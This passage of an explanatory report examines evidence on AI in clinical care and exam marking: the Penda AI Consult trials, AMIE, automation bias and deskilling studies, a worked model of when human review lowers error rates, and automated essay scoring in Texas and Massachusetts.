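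In MASAI, the software alone determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram, but a radiologist always decided whether to recall the woman. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study estimated that AI as the only first reader would have detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (0.93 to 1.04), which met the study's test of non-inferiority. Radiologists still discussed every mammogram that the AI flagged before recalling anyone.

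### Language models in Nairobi clinics

Njeri, a clinical officer at a Nairobi clinic, heard a whoosh in a baby's chest that could mean a heart defect. A specialist confirmed it. Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed it "on any other day", and credited AI Consult, the tool that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health. Two large studies have tested whether catching problems this way leads to better care.

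#### The Penda and OpenAI study

Between January and April 2025, Penda randomly gave half of the clinical officers at 15 clinics access to AI Consult, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. For the other half, the software ran in the background without showing its output. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across 39,849 visits with 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

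During the first month, clinicians often ignored the tool's red warnings. In both groups, about 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, although only the AI group could see the warnings. Penda then made the software faster, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red warnings fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group, and the effect on errors also changed.

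| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the results imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. That is one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits that triggered a red warning at the first check fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group over the study, but did not fall in the other group.

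The physicians rated notes without seeing the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to add missing details, and by the end of the study the AI group's notes were about 20% longer. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better documentation rather than better care. The raters also agreed only modestly on which visits contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

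Evidence on the patients' health was inconclusive. When Penda called eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. Patients who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere, so their answers may partly reflect whether they got the medicine they wanted.

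Penda's safety reports included two deaths that AI Consult might have helped to prevent. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician without access to the tool, which had produced several red warnings in the background without displaying them. An infant with low oxygen died in the AI group during the first month, when red warnings did not always appear on the screen. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

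#### The randomised follow-up

Four days after that study ended, a trial with patient health as its main outcome began at 16 Penda clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,347 of their patients for two weeks. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned moves to emergency care, missed diagnoses and deaths. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the clinician was in.

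Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the comparison group's.

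The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but not a smaller benefit. Its results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions.

The tool did better on other measures. The odds that the expert panel rated a diagnosis as appropriate were 74% higher with AI (28% to 136%), and the results for treatment plans were similar. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents. Patient satisfaction was the same in both groups. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

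The trial did not include coaching or incentives to use the tool, and clinicians often did not follow its advice. The panel examined 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought their choice was justified in only 28%. The comparison group may also have benefited indirectly from AI Consult, since some of its members had probably used the tool in the earlier study.

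When a trial finds better notes but no clear change in health, care may have improved by too little for the trial to detect, or the notes may have improved more than the care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used a design that can distinguish between these explanations. At two clinics in Nigeria, a health worker drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient and judged the plans from before and after the feedback without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a further check that did not depend on the notes.

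### Chatbots that question patients

Unlike AI Consult, Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) communicates directly with patients, interviewing them by text. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 adults at a Boston primary care clinic in 2025. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received a transcript. Researchers from Google and the hospital ran the study.

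A physician watched each chat live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, or asked to stop, but no physician had to. By the rule of three, no stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Supervisors commented in three chats, once to check for symptoms of an emergency, once to explain when to seek urgent care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. After each chat, the supervisor also talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

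Eight weeks later, physicians determined the final diagnoses of 98 patients from their medical records. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities had included the final diagnosis for 88 patients (90%) and ranked it first for 56%. Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' doctors, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

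The doctors had an advantage because they, unlike AMIE, could examine patients and order tests. But most of the doctors who answered a survey had read AMIE's suggestions before the appointment, so their agreement with AMIE is weaker evidence in its favour than it seems. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it depended on the judgement of a clinician who may have seen AMIE's suggestions. A study of 98 patients could also easily miss a real difference in safety.

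The patients were not typical either. The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and Brodeur and colleagues excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems. Patients also needed a computer and had to speak mainly English. The study had no comparison group without AMIE, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved anyone's health.

Like the Therabot trial, other chatbot studies have had people oversee the chatbot. The French insurer Alan offers its members a chatbot called Mo, and physicians rate each of its replies within 15 minutes.

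### From advice to autonomous decisions

A system that gets good results with a clinician present may still be unsafe without one, because the clinician may have stopped its worst errors. In the randomised Penda trial, the panel considered 42 of the 1,000 red warnings unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians could ignore that advice, but a program that carried out its own recommendations would have acted on all 42.

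The errors the tool fails to flag would be a bigger problem. In the earlier Penda study, physicians found a treatment error in 34% of the visits where AI Consult's final signal on treatment was green, meaning it raised no concern. That is tolerable when the tool advises a clinician, who is still responsible for the plan, because the tool only has to catch some of the mistakes. It would be unacceptable if the tool approved treatment by itself.

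Poor results are just as hard to interpret. AI Consult barely reduced treatment errors in its first month but clearly reduced them later, with the same underlying model. If Penda had stopped the study after a month, the model would have looked ineffective, even though much of the problem was slow software and warnings that clinicians ignored. Epic's poor result in 2021 was stronger evidence against the model itself, because researchers compared its scores directly with diagnoses, and coaching clinicians would not have made those scores accurate.

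The Penda panel judged most clinicians' responses to red warnings unjustified. Supporters of autonomy could cite this as some evidence that software would do better without clinicians who disregard good advice. But that advice depended on examination findings that clinicians supplied, and someone would still have to examine patients and notice signs such as a whoosh in a baby's chest. Both Penda studies tested GPT-4o, and much stronger models now exist, so the error rates of current systems may be quite different.

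Settling the question requires a trial that randomly assigns some patients to software that acts alone and others to a clinician working with or without the software. The trial at the Bangladeshi eye clinic made this comparison for a single yes-or-no test, but its main outcome was how many patients the clinic could see.

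## Whether human review catches AI errors

Many of the laws and pilots described so far rely on a person to check the AI's decisions. Reviewers sometimes overrule the AI when it was right, so their checks improve decisions only if they correct more errors than they introduce.

Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of its correct outputs. The final error rate is

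*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The first term is the rate of AI errors that the reviewer misses, and the second is the rate of new errors that the reviewer makes. Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, which means *ec* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*w*.

If an AI made errors in 5% of 10,000 cases, it would make 500 errors. A reviewer who corrected 40% of them would fix 200 and miss 300. If the reviewer also wrongly overturned 3% of the 9,500 correct outputs, that would add 285 errors. Review would therefore raise the total to 585 errors, and the error rate from 5% to 5.85%.

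| AI error rate (*e*) | Errors corrected (*c*) | Correct outputs overturned (*w*) | Final error rate | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 3% | 5.85% | Worse |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 3.95% | Better |
| 5% | 70% | 3% | 4.35% | Better |
| 20% | 40% | 3% | 14.4% | Better |
| 1% | 40% | 3% | 3.57% | Worse |

At an error rate of 5%, correct outputs outnumber errors by 19 to 1, so *c* has to be more than 19 times *w* for review to help. At 1%, it has to be more than 99 times *w*. A reviewer who clearly helped with a mediocre program can therefore do harm with a better one, even if *c* and *w* stay the same.

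The model gives all errors equal weight. In the worked example, review would still be worthwhile if the errors it corrected were on average about one and a half times as harmful as those it added. A reviewer who stops dangerous overdoses but sometimes orders an unnecessary blood test easily meets that condition. The values of *c* and *w* also depend on the reviewer's skill, time and information.

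### Doctors given wrong advice

Researchers can estimate *c* by giving doctors wrong advice on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists of every experience level rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% correctly and inexperienced ones 19.8%.

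Doctors can also be misled when the software flags nothing. In another experiment in the same review, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

Both experiments included far more AI errors than a clinic would see, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Evidence from ordinary care is more encouraging, at least for results that doctors can easily check. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians rejected the wrong diagnosis in three quarters of cases, but 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

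Advice from language models is harder to check against a picture or a tracing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

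Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If the three flawed cases account for the whole difference, accuracy in those cases was about 62%. That would be a fairly high value of *c*, but consulting the AI was voluntary. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 30% of participants did not consult it. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

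*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A second human opinion can therefore mislead a reviewer too.

### When the AI does better alone

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders, who did not know which physicians had GPT-4, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

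The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have rejected good answers or written weaker prompts than the researchers, who had refined theirs. In a follow-up trial on treatment decisions, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians scored higher with GPT-4 than without it, but they also took longer. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that they did not automatically outperform GPT-4 working alone.

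Some of the same researchers then tried to improve how doctors and AI work together. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, customised GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the doctor, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise both analyses. On the same cases as the 2024 trial, 70 physicians scored 82% with this system when they went first, 85% when the AI went first, and 75% without it. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly higher than the physicians' scores with the system.

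The gap was larger with a newer model. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, on complex cases. The top three diagnoses included the right one in 37.2% of answers without AI, 57.5% of answers with suggestions from GPT-5, and 77.1% of answers from GPT-5 alone. The doctors in the AI group answered before they saw the suggestion. In 178 cases their first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, and they corrected their answer in only 85 of those cases.

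A dermatology study provides enough detail to calculate *e*, *c* and *w*. In Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer and sources of an AI system called CORA, and could change their minds. The published counts imply the following for their 736 decisions:

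- CORA was wrong in 92, so *e* was 12.5%.
- Physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those 92, so *c* was 34%.
- Physicians ended up with the wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where CORA was right, so *w* was 10%.

The physicians' final error rate was 17.4% with CORA, compared with 29.2% without it. Accepting every one of CORA's answers would have lowered the error rate further.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
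|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The trials scored answers differently, so the figures are comparable only within a row. They are also weak evidence for removing the doctor. In the 2024 trial, a clinician had already questioned and examined each patient, and someone had then selected and summarised the facts. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for diagnosis without physician oversight. The trials do undermine the assumption that a doctor with an accurate AI must be at least as accurate as the AI alone.

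Training may help doctors to accept good advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested 60 physicians, all of whom had taken an AI course. Bentegeac and colleagues report its result as 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without. This trial also did not measure the effect of the training, because it had no untrained physicians for comparison.

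### Whether explanations help

An explanation should let a reviewer find the flaw in a wrong answer. It can also make the wrong answer more convincing.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats. Seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. Seeing only a diagnosis or a ranked list of five possibilities produced smaller gains that could be due to chance.

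Seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting its wrong diagnoses. They repeated a wrong answer about 30% of the time when it came with reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when it came with little or no explanation. With the ranked list, they repeated the wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage. Some of the benefit of the reasoning may therefore have come from GPT-4 giving more accurate answers, and not from radiologists checking them better.

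Citations had a clearer drawback in the dermatology study. When CORA was right and physicians had been wrong, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% if they did not. But when CORA was wrong and physicians had been right, they kept their own answer only 35% of the time if they thought a source supported CORA's, compared with 92% if they did not. Those last figures come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign the supporting citations at random. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing physicians the model's reasoning also failed to reduce the harm from biased answers.

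How easily a doctor can check an answer may matter more than whether the answer comes with an explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to check. A radiologist can recheck a marked spot on a scan in seconds, but checking a diagnosis may take as much work as making one.

### Whether doctors lose skill

A reviewer who relies on AI for years may become less able to catch its errors, which is called deskilling. This would lower *c* over time and leave the clinic worse off whenever the software failed.

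In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for deskilling at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on the software was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

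Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 unaided colonoscopies (22.4%). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period.

The study cannot show that AI caused the decline, because anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the two groups of patients differed in several ways and that statistical adjustment may not remove all the effects of those differences. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and shorter inspections find less. This matters because doctors seem to have been busier in the second period. The study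 counted 1,382 colonoscopies in that period, including those done with AI, which was 74% more than in the first. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

A Norwegian trial has since found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

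| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian trial, AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with odds of detection from 24% lower to 12% higher afterwards, so a loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The trial had no group that never used AI, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

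Other studies suggest that doctors learn from working with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees taught with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but it included only six doctors. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also describes longer-term data as reassuring. All of this evidence concerns spotting growths on a screen, so it gives little indication of whether doctors who get their diagnoses from a chatbot will still be able to make their own.

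### Time pressure and volume

Doctors in most of these experiments had plenty of time. Those using GPT-4 in the 2024 trial spent a median of almost nine minutes per case, while the clinician in the earlier example, who signs 300 AI decisions in an eight-hour shift, has 96 seconds for each.

If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, that clinician sees three errors in the shift. At a *c* of 40%, they correct an average of 1.2 of them, so each correction takes almost seven hours of work. At a *w* of 3%, they also make nine correct decisions wrong. A clinician who approves everything without reading it has a *c* and a *w* of zero, so their signature leaves the error rate at 1%.

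Most alerts are false, and clinicians can get used to dismissing them. This alert fatigue is partly a reasonable response to experience. Even with the revised Epic sepsis model, a nurse who dismissed every alert would be right at least 95% of the time, but would miss every patient the software had correctly identified.

### Designing better review

A doctor who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's analysis cannot be anchored by it when forming that answer, but Everett and colleagues found no overall advantage to answering first. Doctors who did so scored three points lower overall than those who saw the analysis first, a difference that chance could explain. They scored nearly nine points lower on final diagnoses and next steps. The trial included no deliberate AI errors, so it could not measure whether answering first protects doctors against bad advice.

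The doctor's answer also influenced the AI's. When the AI received the doctor's answer with the case, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it worked first. For a second opinion to be independent, the doctor and the AI each need to answer before seeing the other's answer. Even then, the doctor may defer to the AI afterwards. In the dermatology study, physicians abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers after CORA disagreed with them, whereas in the kidney trial only 1 of 69 correct answers was abandoned because of a wrong suggestion. Judging first also takes as much of the doctor's time as working without AI. Its surest benefit is a record of the doctor's initial opinion, from which a hospital can calculate *c* and *w*.

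**Seeded test cases.** A hospital can add cases with known answers to the review queue and count how many planted errors reviewers catch, as in the trials. With 50 planted errors and a true catch rate (*c*) of 40%, the measured rate would usually fall between about 26% and 54%, so a test this small gives only a rough estimate. The hospital also needs to plant correct outputs, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything. The system must remove planted cases before they affect a patient. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors more common, but none of these trials tested that.

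**Reviewing only uncertain cases.** Suppose the software flags the fifth of cases in which its output is least certain, and these contain 70% of its errors. In the original example, the 2,000 flagged cases would contain 350 errors, and the other 8,000 would contain 150. The same reviewer, with the same *c* and *w*, would correct 140 errors and add about 50. The final error rate would be 4.1%, compared with 5% without review and 5.85% with review of every case, and the reviewer would do a fifth of the work of a full review. If the flags were no better than chance, reviewing the flagged cases would raise the rate to about 5.2%.

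A recent trial supports directing doctors' attention in this way. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two measures together, so it is unclear which one helped. The physicians could also check every case, whereas in a system that sends only flagged cases to a doctor, no doctor would see the errors that the AI made with high confidence.

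**Random audits.** Finding any of the 150 errors among the unflagged cases requires checking a sample, as Utah plans to do in the last stage of its refill pilot. A random 5% sample would be 400 cases, with seven or eight errors among them. The reviewer in the example would spot three of these and wrongly object to about 12 correct decisions, so four-fifths of the reported errors would be false. An audit therefore needs more accurate judgments than everyday review does. Two specialists could decide each case without seeing the AI's answer, with a third to settle disagreements, or the hospital could wait to see how the patient fares. An audit comes too late to help the patients in the sample and does not directly help the rest, but it can show whether the software is still accurate enough to use.

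Rotating doctors through regular periods of work without AI might preserve their skills. The Polish centres already turned the AI off on some days, and detection fell on those days. This is weak evidence against rotation, because nobody knows how doctors with constant AI would have done. Rotation at least makes a decline visible. But if the software helps, patients seen on days without it lose that benefit. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. For reading images or records, doctors could instead practise on old cases with known answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes auditing doctors' unaided skill as a routine safety measure, but nobody has yet shown that such audits protect patients.

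## AI marking of exams and coursework

Exam boards have long checked human examiners by mixing in scripts that already have agreed marks, and they stop examiners whose marks differ too much from the agreed ones. They can test marking software in the same way. This is easier than testing software in a hospital, because an essay stays the same however many people read it. But no laboratory test can establish an essay's correct mark, so when the software and an examiner disagree, a third marker can only add another opinion.

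### How automated marking works

Machines have marked multiple-choice exams for decades by comparing answers with a key. Essay-marking software instead learns from thousands of essays that people have marked, then predicts the mark a person would give a new one.

Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes an engine of this kind, which marks written answers in STAAR, the state's school tests. It measures grammar, spelling, sentence variety and meaning. For each part of an essay's score, one model learns to predict the first human marker's score and another learns to predict the second marker's. The engine combines the two. It also estimates how likely its score is to match a human's, and the state uses that estimate to decide which scripts people should read:

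1. Answers that break simple rules get zero and no human reading. An essay fails if it has fewer than nine words, for example, or if 80% of it is copied.
2. People mark a random tenth of answers, which shows how well the engine is doing.
3. Expert markers take answers with odd features, such as many words the engine has never seen.
4. People also mark the answers on which the engine's confidence is in the lowest tenth.

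Human markers score answers without seeing the engine's score, and their score replaces it. In spring 2024, the engine autonomously decided the final score for about 72% of 9.7 million answers. About one essay in ten got an automatic zero.

An engine like this must be trained on each question separately. New Hampshire went back to human marking in 2024 because its engine was not yet trained on the new writing questions, New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported.

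A large language model can mark answers without those thousands of marked scripts. An examiner gives it the question, the mark scheme and perhaps a few sample answers, and it returns a mark with reasons. A teacher can therefore use it on a question written that morning, but will have no marked scripts to check its marks against unless someone marks a sample by hand.

### What an agreement score measures

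Testing companies usually report quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large gaps much more than small ones:

κ = 1 − Σ(*w*·*O*) / Σ(*w*·*E*)

*O* is the number of scripts with a given pair of marks, one from the human and one from the machine. *E* is the number expected if each marker gave out each mark as many times as they actually did, but to scripts at random. The weight *w* is the square of the gap between the two marks, so a gap of two counts four times as much as a gap of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

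Suppose a human and a machine each mark 100 short essays out of 2.

| Human's mark | Machine gives 0 | Machine gives 1 | Machine gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 6 | 28 | 6 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 24 | 30 |

The markers differ by one mark on 24 essays and never by two, so Σ(*w*·*O*) is 24. By chance, they would differ by one mark on 48 essays and by two on 18, so Σ(*w*·*E*) is 48 + 4 × 18, or 120. Kappa is therefore 1 − 24/120, or 0.80. If the markers instead differed by one mark on 12 essays and by two on 6, they would give the same mark more often (82% of the time instead of 76%), but kappa would fall to 0.70.

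If students need a 2 to pass, the machine has failed 6 of the 30 whom the human would have passed and passed 6 whom the human would have failed, yet most testing companies would accept its kappa of 0.80. Kappa also doesn't reflect who those students are, so it would still be 0.80 if all six wrongly failed students were still learning English. The average mark wouldn't show the problem either, because the machine marked too high as often as too low. Only a separate calculation for each group, and another at the pass mark, would show it.

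The Texas results show the same pattern. On the random sample of essays, kappa ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, above the state's minimum of 0.70, but the engine and the human markers gave exactly the same score only 49% to 61% of the time. Two people scoring the same essay separately on a shorter scale did not do much better, agreeing exactly 60% to 74% of the time, and the engine's models agreed with a person about as often. The agency also compared the engine's scores with human scores by sex, ethnicity, poverty and whether students were learning English, and concluded that the scoring was fair.

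*The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) distinguishes reliability, meaning that repeated marking gives the same result, from validity, meaning that the result measures what it should. Even perfect agreement between markers would not establish validity. Markers of a ten-word spelling test, for example, would nearly always agree, but the test is a poor measure of how well a child writes. In 2014 Les Perelman of MIT and a group of students built a program that strung pretentious words into meaningless essays, and commercial engines gave some of them high marks. Because good writers tend to use longer words, an engine that rewards long words can match human markers on ordinary scripts but fail on a script written to exploit this.

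### Texas

Texas introduced the engine in December 2023, and the number of zeros on written answers rose in that first round. The state replied that most December test-takers were retaking the test. That explanation did not fit Lewisville, where some students take the test for the first time in December. The district's superintendent told The Texas Tribune (2024) that zeros had increased drastically there too, and that the district could not tell whether the question or the engine had caused the increase.

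Texas school districts can ask for a human to rescore a test. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that districts made 2,758 such requests for reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about 21% of those it rescored.

The share of rescored marks that rose does not by itself show a high error rate, because a rescore can only raise a mark or leave it unchanged. At the 2024 agreement rates, a fresh human reading would differ from the engine on 39% to 51% of essay scores. If half of those differences favoured the student, 20% to 25% of scores would rise through ordinary disagreement between markers. Districts also choose tests they expect to go up. Computers had first marked 58% of the raised scores, although they mark about three quarters of all answers, so human-marked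 answers were over-represented among the increases. This does not show that the engine is the better marker, since people mark the scripts that are difficult for the engine.

The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reported that scores rose on 85% of roughly 450 rescored third-grade tests from Dallas in 2025, nearly 40% of them by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Statewide, about 70% of rescored third-grade tests rose. Ordinary disagreement between markers would not produce such frequent and large increases, even if districts carefully selected which tests to submit. Something was probably wrong with third-grade scoring that year, and good results in the other grades could easily have concealed it.

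Several districts had sued over the state's testing system, partly because of computer scoring. A Texas appeals court ruled for the state in July 2025. The court wrote that rescoring shows whether the engine and a human agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". This is true of a single essay, but it is a less persuasive argument when most of the score changes in one grade are in the same direction and by several points.

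A small change in a mark can decide whether a student passes. At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 rescored tests went up. Seven students moved from failing to passing, and some of them no longer had to take remedial English. A rescore costs $50 if the mark stays the same, and the school's principal doubted that its mostly low-income parents would risk the money. The district took on that risk instead, but students in districts that don't are less likely to get a wrong mark corrected.

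Texas estimates that using only human markers would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. If the state charged for every unsuccessful request in 2026, districts would owe about $2.6 million, so schools would bear a cost that offsets some of the saving. Texas is due to replace STAAR in the 2027–28 school year.

### The Massachusetts error

In July 2025 a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that three pupils' scores did not fit their essays. An assistant superintendent re-marked the essays and found that two scores were off by a point or two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she thought it deserved 6. The state's contractor traced the problem to a technical fault and rescored about 1,400 of the 750,000 essays, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025).

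People also score 10% of the essays, about 75,000, as a check on the AI. If that sample was random, it would have included about 140 of the wrongly scored essays. That is few enough to miss among thousands of ordinary disagreements, and it would barely change kappa. The teacher could find the fault from three essays because she knew how those pupils wrote. Massachusetts lets districts see preliminary results and report discrepancies before it releases the final ones. Without that step, the errors might have reached families. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education is more cautious with grade 10 essays and has each one scored twice.

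### Language models as markers

In a 2025 study, Jonas Flodén of the University of Gothenburg had ChatGPT mark 463 answers from three master's-level exams, three times each. For whole exams, 70% of its scores were within 10% of the teachers' scores, but it gave the same final grade in only 30% of cases and a neighbouring grade in another 45%. It also avoided very high and very low marks on individual questions, which lowers the best students' scores and raises those of the weakest. The study used GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than later models, so the error rates are out of date. Any marker can give scores close to a teacher's and still give different grades.

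A language model may give the same essay different marks on different runs, because it normally chooses its words partly at random. If the mark varies by about 1 point from run to run, the average of four independent runs varies by about half a point, but averaging cannot correct a model that is always a point too harsh. This variation also complicates appeals, since a student near a grade boundary could reasonably ask for another run.

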